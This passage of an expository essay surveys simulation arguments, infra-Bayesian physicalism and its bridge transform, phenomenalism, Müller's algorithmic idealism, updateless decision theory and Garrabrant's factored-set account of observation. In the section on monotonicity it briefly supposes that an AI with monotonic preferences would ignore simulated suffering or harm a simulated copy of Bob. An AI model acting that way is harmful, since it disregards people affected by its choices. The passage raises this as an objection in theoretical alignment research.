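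Kipping adds that if humanity began to run such simulations, it would become very probable that we are in one. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas argues that finding many simulations need not raise that probability. He also replaces the premise that the ratio of simulated to ordinary people is high with a premise about expectations. The old premise depends partly on how many people live outside all simulations, and Thomas notes that people inside a simulation could have little evidence about that.

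Schwarz is moderately confident that he is not simulated, partly because he thinks simulation scenarios are less probable before any evidence comes in. He groups them with sceptical scenarios that nobody should take seriously. In one of these, the world has been just as we have observed it but will turn into plum jam tomorrow. This fits our evidence perfectly, so only a very low prior lets us dismiss it. In another, he is Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating a café and a laptop. If simulated people are wrong about having bodies and sitting at tables, their scenario resembles this one.

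Chalmers holds that people who believe "there are trees" need not be wrong, because the belief is true as long as something plays the right causal role. Schwarz isn't convinced, but he says that even if Chalmers is right, the scenario would still add a hidden layer of reality for which we have no use, like angels who fill a café without touching ordinary matter.

Schwarz's second reason is that our evidence fits simulation scenarios less well. He expects most programs that generate experiences to generate poor and chaotic ones, while his own are rich and coherent. He rejects the objection that whoever runs the simulations would want them to be rich, because we aren't entitled to assume anything about what such people want, or even that they exist, since the computers might have formed by chance.

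The first reason is the stronger one, and it depends on the kind of prior. Under Solomonoff's method, a simulation with a short bridge can start out *more* probable than the ordinary world. Schwarz would presumably count this against the method. The second reason is weaker because it infers which experiences exist from which programs could exist. If a few programs produced nearly all simulated experiences, in rich detail, it would hardly matter that most possible programs are chaotic.

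Schwarz also has a diagnosis of what goes wrong in Bostrom's argument, and he develops it with Boltzmann brains. Let Physics be everything we take ourselves to know about the physical world, including that we live on a planet, and let Boltzmann be the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(Boltzmann | Physics) · P(Physics) = P(Physics | Boltzmann) · P(Boltzmann)

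The right-hand side is 0, because a Boltzmann brain doesn't live on a planet. If physics predicts many such brains, and the agent is equally likely to be any being with its experiences, then P(Boltzmann | Physics) is high. So P(Physics) would have to be 0, and the agent would have to reject the physics that led it to consider Boltzmann brains. Schwarz would rather reject the assumption that all beings with the same experience deserve equal weight. Srednicki and Hartle also reject equal weighting when they give Boltzmann brains no weight, but they call this a working assumption, while Schwarz considers it a requirement of rationality.

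Schwarz thinks the simulation argument fails in the same way, since it relies on empirical findings about brains and computers that simulated people would have no right to trust. But he admits that the parallel is imperfect, because if Chalmers is right, simulated people can be correct about their brains and computers and mistaken only in thinking that nothing lies beyond them. Someone could then believe on empirical grounds that they are simulated without undermining those grounds. Schwarz still rejects the equal weighting, because he gives a low prior to any scenario in which our ways of ruling out hidden layers are unreliable.

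Giving simulated copies negligible weight is hardest to accept when an agent has good evidence about its own copies. Suppose an engineer runs the same program in 999 simulated rooms and one real one, and truthfully tells every copy about the setup. The program's evidence about the engineer is equally reliable in all 1,000 rooms, so it still holds if the program concludes that it is probably simulated. If the program gives the simulated rooms negligible weight, 999 of the 1,000 copies will be wrongly confident that they are in the real room.

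## Deriving from physics which computations are being run

So far the agent has always had a bridge rule, or several to choose between. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel proposed in 2021, is meant to calculate the link between the world model and the agent's observations that such a rule would supply. Its hypotheses describe the physical world from no particular point of view. The *bridge transform* then determines which programs that world runs, and the agent looks for its own program among them. Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism.

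### Programs whose output is already settled

A thermometer responds to the temperature of a room if its reading would be different were the room warmer. A similar test seems to suit programs. A world runs a program if something in that world would be different had the program's output been different.

But the output of a program is a mathematical fact. Let G be the agent's program, and suppose that when G receives an image of a red room, it decides to lift the left hand. It then makes the same decision in every possible world that runs it, just as 7 × 9 is 63 in every possible world. A model with correct mathematics gives "left" probability 1 and "right" probability 0. It contains no world in which G decides differently, so the test has nothing to compare. The agent, however, doesn't know what it will decide, because it hasn't finished the calculation.

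The agent therefore needs a way to be uncertain about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, including the output of its own program. Giving each output a probability of 1/2 is too definite for the bridge transform.

### Sets of probability distributions

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no weights to make one more likely than another. An agent with such a hypothesis judges each plan by its worst expected loss over the set. For example, complete ignorance about a coin toss is the set of all distributions over heads and tails, not the single distribution that gives each side probability 1/2.

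Kosoy gave Filan an example of why this helps. Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a pattern that the agent could learn, but it has no correct hypothesis about the odd-numbered bits. If it assumes that the odd bits are fair coin tosses when two thirds of them are 0, ordinary conditionalization can stop it from learning the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even bits without specifying the odd ones.

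The bridge transform applies this to programs. Let Γ be the set of all possible assignments γ of an output to every program under consideration. Ten programs that each output 0 or 1 give 1,024 such assignments, only one of which is mathematically correct. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states, or possible histories of the whole world. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so Φ can contain states of tennis balls in one hypothesis and states of quantum fields in another.

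A joint hypothesis Θ, which connects mathematics with physics, is then a set of distributions over pairs (γ, φ). For example, if a computer displays a program's result, Θ should allow only pairs in which the number on the screen matches the output γ assigns to that program.

Each member of Θ is an assignment of probabilities that may add up to less than 1. If Θ contains one assignment, it also contains every assignment that is the same or lower everywhere. The transform uses this to discard cases without rescaling the rest.

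### The definition of the bridge transform

The transform adds a third item to each pair, a subset α of Γ containing the output assignments that the physical world leaves open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If every γ in α gives the answer 63, the world runs this calculation. If one γ in α gives 16 and another 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer. In such a world, nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 things in a 7-by-9 grid.

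The set can also narrow down the answer without determining it. For example, a world might contain a record that 7 × 9 is odd but nothing that depends on which odd number it is.

The definition specifies which probability assignments ω over triples (γ, α, φ) belong to the transform of Θ, written Br(Θ). There are two conditions:

1. ω(γ, α, φ) is above 0 only if γ is in α.
2. For every function f from Γ to Γ, the assignment ω_f is in Θ, where ω_f(γ′, φ) = Σ ω(γ, α, φ), and the sum runs over all γ and α such that f(γ) = γ′ and γ′ is in α.

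The first condition requires the actual outputs to be in α, the set of outputs that the physical world leaves open. For the second, we change the outputs in any way we like while keeping the physical state the same, and discard the cases in which the new outputs are outside α. The joint hypothesis must still permit what remains. So α can include an output only if the hypothesis would still permit the same physical state with that output.

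Kosoy and Appel say that most of the justification for this definition comes from its mathematical properties rather than from intuition.

### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is only one program, with output 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of a lamp that is either off or on. Then α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. The first two mean the world runs the program, and the last means it doesn't.

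The hypothesis is that the lamp always copies the output, so it is on for 1 and off for 0. To test whether the world could fail to run the program, we put all the probability on the triple (0, {0, 1}, off), in which the output is 0, the lamp is off and the world leaves the output open. If f changes every output to 1, we have to keep this case because 1 is in {0, 1}, and the result is output 1 with the lamp off. The hypothesis doesn't permit that, so this triple fails.

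The triple (0, {0}, off) passes. If f leaves the output at 0, the result is output 0 with the lamp off, which the hypothesis permits. If f changes the output to 1, we discard the case because 1 is not in {0}. That leaves an assignment of 0 everywhere, which every joint hypothesis permits. So if the lamp copies the output, the world must run the program.

The same test gives these results for other hypotheses:

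| Joint hypothesis | Result of changing every output to 1 | Does the world run the program? |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp copies the output | Output 1 with the lamp off, not permitted | Yes |
| The lamp is off whatever the output is, and the output is unknown | Output 1 with the lamp off, permitted | Not necessarily |
| The output is certainly 0, and the lamp is off | Output 1, not permitted | Yes |
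| Each output has probability 1/2, and the lamp is off | Output 1 with probability 1, when the hypothesis permits only 1/2 | Yes |

In the third row, the world runs the program although the lamp has nothing to do with it. This would be true even if the lamp went on and off at random, because the test fails as soon as the output changes. The fourth row shows that no single probability distribution can leave the output open. An agent that gives each output probability 1/2 has already ruled out that output 1 is certain, and the transform treats this as information about the output.

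This is why Kosoy says that the transform degenerates for ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, with more or less every program running all the time. For example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2. The test requires an agent that is completely ignorant of the output, including the output of its own program.

The third row also seems to make what the world runs depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned an output, the world contains a record of that output in the agent's memory. Another agent that knows this should agree that the world runs the program. They offer this only as a possibility, and it doesn't seem to cover hypotheses about worlds that don't contain the agent, such as a world with only a lamp, which contains no record of the agent's knowledge of arithmetic.

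### When the lamp is unreliable

The lamp may depend on the output without copying it exactly. Suppose it is on with probability 0.3 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.9 if the output is 1. We can split this into two parts. With probability 0.6, the lamp copies the output. The rest of the time something else determines the lamp, whatever the output is, and this accounts for a probability of 0.3 that it is on and 0.1 that it is off. The lamp is then on with probability 0.3 if the output is 0 and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if the output is 1.

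So the world runs the program with probability at least 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the overlap between the two distributions for the lamp, min(0.3, 0.9) + min(0.7, 0.1). Kosoy and Appel prove that for a program with two possible outputs, this overlap equals the maximum possible probability that the world doesn't run the program.

The answer can change when a hypothesis describes the world in more detail. Suppose the lamp shows the program's output if a coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. If the hypothesis describes only the lamp, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, whatever the output is. The overlap is complete, so the world need not run the program. But if the hypothesis describes both the coin and the lamp, we can work out the output from them, so the world must run the program.

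### How the agent finds itself

To apply this to its own evidence, the agent treats itself as a program G that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. A standard technique called *quining* can give it access to its own source code. "I see a red room" then becomes the claim that the world runs G with a red room as the latest observation.

Kosoy explained the test to Filan using the example of a red room. The agent compares lifting its left hand on seeing a red room with lifting its right hand. A hypothesis about the world predicts that the agent will see a red room if and only if it implies that the choice of hand would make a physical difference. An agent with paralysed arms can still pass this test if the hypothesis describes its computer in enough detail to include where it stores the decision.

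Which inputs count as red depends only on G, so nobody has to specify which bits realise "I see red". Suppose the first bit of the four-bit machine copies G's decision about the red room under one hypothesis, and the last bit copies it under another. The world runs G on a red room under both hypotheses.

Θ still has to specify how physical states depend on the outputs of programs, because the transform takes this as an input. Filan asked whether the agent gets that connection without anyone having to supply it. Kosoy answered that the agent would start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses of all kinds, including ones that connect physics with programs differently or not at all, and would learn which is right. So part of the bridge has moved into the joint hypothesis, where the agent must discover it.

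Kosoy and Appel argue that this part takes far fewer bits, because a hypothesis no longer has to pick out one observer. They estimate that the strange hypothesis about the towel, on which physics changes when the camera goes black, would now need roughly as many extra bits as the agent's own source code. The estimate is hard to check, since their paper doesn't define the simplicity prior. Kosoy told Filan that constructing one would not be difficult.

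Some agents, including people, don't know their source code. Kosoy answers that such an agent can follow the theory as a procedure, and the procedure can have access to its own text even if the agent can't access the rest of its mind. This solves the source code problem but leaves a smaller one, because the agent still has to turn its experiences into inputs for the procedure.

Putnam's rock doesn't automatically pass the test, because a program's output could change without the rock changing. But the test is in one way more permissive than Chalmers's conditions, because it requires only that physical states depend on the output, not that they reproduce the steps leading to it. So a 7-by-9 grid counts as running 7 × 9. A printed table of every decision G would make seems to count as running G too, which few people who think experience depends on causal organisation would accept.

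### Choosing a policy

The agent doesn't use Bayes' law to find a new probability for each hypothesis. It chooses a *policy* in advance, a rule for what to do after every possible history, and compares policies by their expected loss:

Loss(π) = max Σ ω(γ, α) · L(γ, α)

Here L is the loss when the outputs are γ and the world leaves α open. The maximum is over every ω in the transform that is consistent with the agent following policy π. If there are several hypotheses, the agent transforms each one separately, drops the physical states, and then averages the results, weighted by prior probability. It can't average the hypotheses earlier because they may describe the physical world in different terms.

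Evidence matters because a hypothesis affects only the choices it predicts the agent will face. Suppose that under one hypothesis the world runs G only on a red room, and under another it runs G only on a green room. The agent's plan for a red room affects its loss only if the first hypothesis is true. So when the agent sees red, it will act as if the first hypothesis were true, as an agent that conditionalizes would.

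A hypothesis in which the world runs G on every possible input usually has little influence, because every experience then occurs whatever the agent does. This weakens the short program that runs all other programs, one of the junk hypotheses that Solomonoff's method has to penalise by length.

The policy can't cover every occasion on which something runs G. If somebody simulated the agent with false memories, and the agent took responsibility for what it did there, it could never rely on its memory and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore count a history as real only if the world also runs G on every earlier stage of it. An agent that sleeps can still meet this condition, as long as its sequence of actions and observations continues where it left off.

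### The number of copies

The theory doesn't count copies. The world either runs G on a red room or doesn't, perhaps with some probability, and running it on eighty computers is the same as running it on one. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers running an AI in different rooms seem to be two copies. It is less clear whether two servers side by side are two copies, or whether one computer is if it calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays.

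This theory is closest to the rule for agents with several copies that conditions on the thought occurring somewhere. It seems to share that rule's weakness in worlds large enough for every experience to occur, at least for agents with short and simple histories. The theory does not assign a probability to the program in the engineer's 1,000 rooms being in the real one, because all the rooms run the same computation on the same input. The program can only reason about what its decision will affect.

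### More programs can never be worse

The loss L depends on which programs the world runs and what they output, but not directly on the physical state. Kosoy and Appel considered a loss function for physical things such as paperclips, but an agent whose hypotheses describe quantum fields would need a bridge rule to find the paperclips. Their agent can instead want the world to run a simulation of some physics in which there are many paperclips. This agent doesn't care whether the paperclips are simulated.

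This settles Cai's problem, in which two hypotheses make the same predictions but swap gray and black tiles. The transform gives the same result however we relabel the physical states, so the agent cannot prefer one material to the other. This would not satisfy designers who cared about the material itself.

A more serious restriction is the *monotonicity principle*, under which the loss can never go up when the world runs more programs. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it sees a red room or a green room. Its loss can't be higher if the world runs one of these experiences than if it runs neither, or higher if it runs both than if it runs only one.

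The principle follows from the transform. In the second row of the lamp table, (0, {0}, off) and (0, {0, 1}, off) both pass, so the world may run the program even though nothing about the lamp requires it. In general, a hypothesis can establish that the world runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description might reveal that it does, as the coin did.

Now suppose the program simulates a person in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if the world runs it and 0 otherwise. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, which always includes the simulation. The agent's loss is therefore 10 whatever it does, so the transform leaves it with no reason to prevent the suffering.

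Most of us can imagine lives that are worse than no life at all, and worlds it would be better not to create. Monotonicity conflicts with this, because it implies that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome and that adding another world that has no contact with ours can never make things worse. It also makes death the worst outcome for a selfish agent. In Kosoy and Appel's construction for an agent with several copies, only the best-off copy counts.

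Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, beginning with the one they found most plausible:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, and the theory describes a kind of mind that we don't have.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- No agent can be certain that death ends its experience, and people who prefer death to some lives are giving some probability to a better afterlife.
- We should accept the principle and change our preferences.

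The third response doesn't explain why somebody would want to prevent another person's suffering in a world that contains nobody else. They also argued that an AI with monotonic preferences might do little harm in practice. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then something else must already have gone badly wrong. It could also go wrong if it tried to satisfy several people by creating a separate world for each, since terrible things might happen to a copy of Bob in Alice's world. About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory.

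Kosoy has also sketched a way to avoid requiring the loss to be monotonic, for an AI that serves a particular person. The AI would treat that person's actions and observations as special and define its loss in terms of them. But this requires a bridge rule for the person, and describing that rule adds complexity.

### Ogren's revision

In April 2025, Ogren replaced the original transform, which he calls the liberal bridge transform, with the *conservative bridge transform*. He credits the mathematics to Kosoy. The new transform starts with the liberal one and keeps only the assignments in which α is as large as the hypothesis allows. It then adds whatever is needed to make the result a consistent hypothesis. In effect, the world runs a program only if the hypothesis implies that it must.

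If the lamp is off regardless of the program's output, and the agent knows nothing about that output, only α = {0, 1} remains, so the world doesn't run the program. If the program simulates a person in agony, the loss is now 0, and the agent has a reason to keep it at 0.

Ogren also directly defines a hypothesis about running programs, which he calls a *computationalist hypothesis*, as a set of assignments over pairs (γ, α) that satisfies two conditions. The actual outputs must be in α, and if the hypothesis allows the world to leave several outputs open, it must allow each of them to be the correct one. The second condition means an agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 while believing that nothing in the world calculates it.

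Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis, and that every such hypothesis is the transform of some joint hypothesis. These include hypotheses on which the world doesn't run certain programs, which the liberal transform could never produce. He also proves that mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist hypotheses. Another result is that if the world runs program 1 exactly when program 2 outputs 0, and program 2 has only two possible outputs, then the world must also run program 2. Ogren regards these properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

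When a joint hypothesis becomes more specific, the new, conservative transform can add possibilities, whereas the old, liberal one only removes them. Suppose the physical world has only one possible state and an agent knows nothing about the program's output. The conservative transform then implies that the world definitely doesn't run the program. If the agent learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the world definitely does run it. The agent therefore has to abandon a belief it was certain of, which a rational agent should try to avoid.

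The coin and the lamp raise the same problem. An agent whose hypothesis included only the lamp would be certain that the world didn't run the program, and would have to reverse that conclusion on learning about the coin. If the program simulated someone in agony, the agent would have had no reason to look for it.

Kosoy and Appel considered a similar restriction in 2021 but set it aside because they expected that losing monotonicity would damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy now accepts the revision but thinks monotonicity captured something true about learning, which is that an agent can learn that the world runs a program but can't confidently learn that it doesn't. This limits what anyone can prove about how well the agent will do.

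### Proofs and conjectures

Most of the original proofs are about the transform itself, for finite sets of programs and physical states. Kosoy and Appel show that the transform exists for every joint hypothesis, and that dropping α from the result gives back that hypothesis. They also show that if a selfish agent has a fixed boundary with its environment, and the environment doesn't simulate the agent on inputs it never receives, each policy has the same expected loss in this theory as in the Cartesian one.

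No comparable theorem shows that an agent using the theory would learn. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that the paper proved no bounds on the agent's losses, though she expected simple ones to hold. For example, if the agent could run an experiment without any loss and the result revealed which universe it was in, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. Ogren still describes the missing theory of learning as the biggest gap. He would also like a short list of requirements that only one bridge transform can satisfy, because the present definitions might not be the right ones.

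Kosoy's hope that the theory will defeat hostile simulation hypotheses also rests partly on a conjecture. She told Filan that she expected a theorem ruling out such disagreements between an AI and its users, because the priors of physicalist agents don't favour their own points of view. She and Appel claim only that the simulation hypotheses would lose their overwhelming advantage, though some would remain.

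Quantum mechanics is a harder test, because physicists disagree about what its mathematics describes. In the sketch that Kosoy gave Filan, every measurable quantity has a definite value, and the standard quantum rule gives the probabilities for each quantity separately. The hypothesis allows any correlations between the quantities, so it is a set of distributions. In the worst case under monotonicity, the universe runs as few programs as possible. Kosoy believed she could prove that this reproduces the usual predictions of quantum mechanics, but at the time she had worked out the details only for simple special cases.

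## Reasoning without a separate translation rule

Kosoy and Appel's agent can work out which programs a world runs, but its hypotheses must still specify how physical states depend on those programs. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger asks whether an agent could drop such links. If an agent is purely physical and comes to understand itself completely, perhaps its description of its experiences should merge with its description of the world.

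Bensinger doubts that it would. Learning takes one process that brings in new information and another that changes in response. An agent with only the first would see colours without expecting anything, and one with only the second would never change its picture of the world. Because the two processes do different jobs, he expects an agent to need some way of telling them apart, even if it knows that both are physical. He allows that a design might combine them but doesn't know what such a design would look like.

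### Building the world out of experience

An old way to avoid translation is to describe the world in terms of experience. Phenomenalists hold that statements about physical objects are really about the experiences people have or would have. On this view, "there is a red cloth in the next room" means roughly that anyone who had the experience of walking into the next room would have the experience of seeing red. If every statement about the world had such a translation, hypotheses would predict experiences directly.

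Rudolf Carnap made the most detailed attempt to define everything in terms of experience in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau*, from its German title. He starts with elementary experiences, each of which is everything one person experiences at a given moment, not yet divided into colours or sounds. The only relation he assumes between them is that a person remembers one as partly similar to another. He has to define everything else, including colours, from this relation.

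Suppose, in a simplified case, that one experience contains red, a second contains red and green, and a third contains green. Carnap's method can use only the facts that the first experience resembles the second and the second resembles the third, not the descriptions of their colors. It groups the experiences into the largest sets in which every experience resembles every other. This gives two sets, one containing the first and second experiences and the other containing the second and third. These sets then serve as red and green, respectively.

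Nelson Goodman pointed out that the method can fail. If the three experiences contain red and green, green and blue, and blue and red, respectively, each resembles both of the others. The method then groups all three into a single set, although no colour occurs in all of them. Such coincidences may be rare in a long and varied life, but the method does not rule them out.

The next step, from colours in a visual field to colours in the world, is harder. Carnap gives rules for assigning colours to points in space and time, such as keeping the colours of things as steady as the experiences allow. W. V. Quine objected in 1951 that these rules don't translate "this colour is at this point" into statements about experience. They select the best assignment for all the experiences so far, and a new experience can change it. The rules therefore serve as a bridge rule. In the preface to the second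 edition, Carnap gave up the claim that concepts of things can be defined in terms of experience.

Roderick Chisholm offered a more general argument in 1948. Suppose "this cloth is red" implies that anyone who looks at it will see red. A statement keeps its implications when we add information. But if we add that the only light in the room is blue, it no longer follows that anyone who looks at the cloth will see red. So the original statement didn't imply it. A phenomenalist can restrict the claim to normal light and healthy eyes, but these are physical conditions and need translating too.

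C. I. Lewis, whom Chisholm was criticising, replied that the statement only makes the experience probable, and further information can change a probability. This answers the argument, but the phenomenalist now needs P(E | s), the probability of seeing red given the cloth, the light and the eyes, which is a noisy bridge rule.

### Predicting the next observer state

In *Law without law*, the physicist Müller (2017) also starts from the observer but doesn't try to translate statements about objects. He represents an observer's state as a finite string of bits that records all the information in the observer, including its present observations and its memories, conscious or not. The observer gains one bit at a time, and the chance of each next bit is the probability Solomonoff induction gives it, rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to 1.

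In Solomonoff induction, these numbers are someone's predictions about an unknown process, whereas Müller takes them to be the actual chances, with no underlying world that produces them. In his example, an insect crawling along the edge of a table has a high chance of falling even if it is too simple to have beliefs.

These chances depend on the programming language, so Müller counts as predictions only what holds in every language. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout therefore makes no difference to the theory. But the theory also gives no definite chance for any particular next bit, and applies only to what happens in the long run.

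Two theorems describe the long run. The first concerns any property that a program can check and that a state can always keep when it gains a bit, such as "at least 90 percent of my bits are 1". If every state so far has had the property, the chance of losing it at the next step approaches zero as the run gets longer. This also holds for contrived properties, such as ending in 1 until the state reaches a million bits and in 0 afterwards. The theorem doesn't determine which of two such properties will persist when they first conflict, though Müller argues that simpler ones usually settle sooner.

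The second theorem applies to any computable rule μ for the probabilities of the next bit. If the shortest program for μ is K(μ) bits long, the observer's chances approach those given by μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). This minimum is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit rule and 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ for a 700-bit rule. Müller doesn't know whether the chances are certain to approach those given by some computable rule, but he assumes they do.

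Müller identifies the observer's apparent external world with the computation carried out by the program for μ. The program reads random bits, carries out a possibly enormous computation, and occasionally prints the observer's next bit. The observer can't calculate Solomonoff's weights, because no computer can, but it can model the program's computation and use the model to predict its own future. Müller says people do much the same when they infer from what they see that a tiger is approaching.

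A short program starts in a simple state and usually becomes more complicated as it runs. An observer that traced its world back in time would therefore find a simple beginning, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. The comparison is loose, because almost any world with a short program would have such a beginning.

Müller again needs a bridge rule to get from the computation to the observer. He uses a *locator function*, which reads the observer's state out of the state of the computation. The program for μ has to include this function, so K(μ) counts the length of the locator as well as the laws, as program lengths do in AIXI and UDASSA. But in Müller's theory no locator can be false. If two computations print the same bits with the same probabilities, they are equally good descriptions of one observer's world. There would be no fact about whether the robot with the 13 cards faced a real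 deck or only a record of colours.

### Other observers, death and copies

Nothing so far guarantees that two observers share a world. Suppose Alice meets Bob, and a second locator function extracts Bob's state from her world. Her world gives a probability that the Bob she sees will see the sun rise tomorrow. Müller's postulates separately give the probability that Bob will see it from his own point of view. A third theorem shows that the two sets of probabilities approach each other as Bob's state grows longer, except in cases to which Alice's world gives probability zero.

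The theorem assumes that a program can compute Bob's locator function, that Bob never forgets anything, and that he always eventually gains another bit, so he lives forever. No person meets these conditions, but Müller thinks ordinary life comes close enough. He expects the two sets of probabilities to differ if Bob's state is much simpler than a description of Alice's world and Bob's place in it, though he doesn't prove this. Bob's own experience would then probably differ from what Alice sees happen to him.

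The theory's implications for death are more troubling. In one example, a meteorite kills Bob in 99 percent of the possible futures of Alice's world. But the postulates give every observer state a successor, so from Bob's point of view, his experience continues. Bob would therefore be right to expect further observations, whereas AIXI is wrong to expect them when it drops an anvil on its head. Müller thinks this result probably comes partly from leaving out forgetting. Every new state contains all of the previous one, and he has no version of the theory in which an observer can lose information.

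The theory also replaces the rules for counting copies. Suppose an observer remembers an orderly life on a planet, and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains are in the same state but will have chaotic experiences next. If every copy counted equally, the observer should expect chaos. For Müller, an observer is its state, so it makes no sense to ask which of the copies it is. What it should expect to see next depends on that state, not on how many brains there are. In his theory, orderly experience is more likely because a short program can generate it.

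*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) applies this approach to a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate them. The patient asks whether they will wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now, that there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that there is nothing more to know. Müller thinks the patient is asking a real question that physics doesn't answer. Asking the simulated person wouldn't help, because they would say yes whether the patient had woken up or a copy with false memories had replaced them. In Müller's theory, the answer is formally the probability of moving from the patient's last state to the first simulated one, but nobody can compute it.

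Even if all this is right, the theory predicts bits, not experiences. Müller says that it doesn't address whether an agent will next experience beauty or joy, and he suggests leaving the question of how experiences depend on states to another field. "I see red" would therefore still need a translation rule, though the rule would apply to the observer's own state instead of a world's. The theory's other claims are far from established. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) corrects an earlier version that presented proposed solutions as results, and describes the approach as an active research programme.

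### Choosing a policy instead of updating

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, keeps a model of the world but doesn't update it on evidence. Like Kosoy and Appel's agent, an updateless agent chooses a policy in advance. It picks the one that would do best on average across all possible worlds, weighted by its original probabilities. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger says this is the only approach he knows of that might remove the need for bridge hypotheses, but that he doesn't understand it well enough to judge.

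Suppose that someone offers the four-bit program a bet whenever it sees red. It wins $3 if H2 is true and loses $4 if H1 is true. If states beginning 11 give it the input "red", it receives this input a quarter of the time under H1 and half the time under H2. Each hypothesis has probability 1/2, so the average gain from accepting the bet on red is

1/2 × 1/2 × $3 − 1/2 × 1/4 × $4 = $0.25

Refusing gains nothing, so accepting is the best policy. An agent that conditionalized would also accept, since it would give H2 a probability of 2/3 after seeing red.

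The two approaches can disagree when a policy affects what happens in worlds where the agent receives a different input. In *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, someone who can predict the agent's decisions tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, they give the agent $10,000, but only if it would have paid after tails. A policy of paying gains an average of $4,950. But an agent that updates on tails and considers only what paying will cause expects to lose $100 by paying, so it refuses.

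Although the updateless agent never calculates P(H | E), it uses the likelihoods 1/4 and 1/2 to evaluate the bet. If states ending in 11 gave it the input "red", both likelihoods would be 1/4, and accepting the bet would lose 12.5 cents on average. The program still needs information about which states give it which input.

In the discussion of Bensinger's posts, a defender of the theory replied that mathematical facts in general have physical consequences, so this knowledge isn't a special rule about experience. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one. A program's output is also a mathematical fact, so an agent can ask what would happen in the world if its program gave a certain output for a certain input. The agent may be unsure which physical systems run its program, just as it may be unsure whether some computer is really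 searching for a counterexample. Any generally intelligent agent has to handle this sort of uncertainty anyway.

A critic answered that the theory might be one aspect of bridging laws but did not replace them. The theory doesn't specify how to find the processes inside a universe that are equivalent to the agent, or which universes to consider. The critic also asked what should happen when the agent gains a new sensor, since the equation selects a map from sequences of sensory inputs to actions, which seems to fix the format of the inputs in advance. The defender suggested encoding all sensory data in some digital format before passing it to the decision procedure. The critic preferred a design that let the agent treat any event in its memory as an observation.

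The defender seems right that the agent doesn't need a separate theory of what it is like to see red. But Putnam's rock shows that finding some map that fits is not enough to recognise which systems run a program. The agent still needs a bridge from physics to programs, such as the one that Kosoy and Appel try to derive. A comment under *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* describes another version of the updateless approach, which avoids dividing hypotheses into physics and bridge by giving the agent an innate model of reality that already contains bridging rules.

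### Defining observation inside the model

Another comment under the same post describes the opposite of AIXI, an agent that knows only about the world and represents each perception as a change in its world model. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, suggests a definition of observation that also stays within the model. The definition refers only to what the agent's choices can affect, not to experiences or sensors.

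A *finite factored set* is a finite set of possible worlds together with a list of features, called factors, where each combination of factor values describes exactly one world. The sixteen states of the four-bit machine, with the four bits as factors, are an example. Two questions about the world are *orthogonal* if their answers depend on separate factors. For example, "Is the first bit 1?" and "Are the last two bits equal?" are orthogonal. Garrabrant proves that two questions are orthogonal exactly when their answers are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This also holds when we consider only the worlds in which some event happens.

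Let A be the question of which option the agent chooses, and let W be a high-level world model that covers everything the agent cares about. The agent observes an event E, relative to W, if two conditions hold:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens.
2. Among the worlds where E doesn't happen, A is orthogonal to W.

The first condition means that the agent's choice can't affect whether E is true. The second means that if E is false, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. Together they let the agent safely choose as if E were true. Both conditions can hold even in a world where E is false.

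Suppose a lamp is red or blue, and the agent chooses whether to press a button if the lamp is red. An alarm rings if the lamp is red and the agent presses the button, and the agent cares only about the alarm. Its choice doesn't affect the lamp, and when the lamp is blue, the alarm is silent whatever the agent chose. By this definition, the agent observes that the lamp is red.

In *transparent Newcomb*, a thought experiment by Gary Drescher, the agent faces two transparent boxes. The small one contains $1,000. The big one contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expects the agent to take only the big box on seeing it full, and nothing otherwise. An agent that treats the full box as settled will take both boxes to gain the extra $1,000. But the predictor foresees this, so the agent finds the big box empty. The first condition fails because the choice affects whether the box is full.

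In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice doesn't affect the coin, so the first condition holds for the event that it lands tails. The second condition fails because, if the coin lands heads, the agent's willingness to pay determines whether it gets $10,000.

| Case | Event | Does the choice affect the event? | Without the event, does the choice affect what the agent cares about? | Does the agent observe the event? |
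|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The lamp is red | No | No | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb | The big box is full | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin lands tails | No | Yes | No |

Garrabrant's definition of observation is best understood as a test of whether an agent may take an event for granted when making a choice, not as an account of seeing. Odd as it sounds, under this definition someone looking at a million dollars in a transparent box doesn't observe that the box is full.

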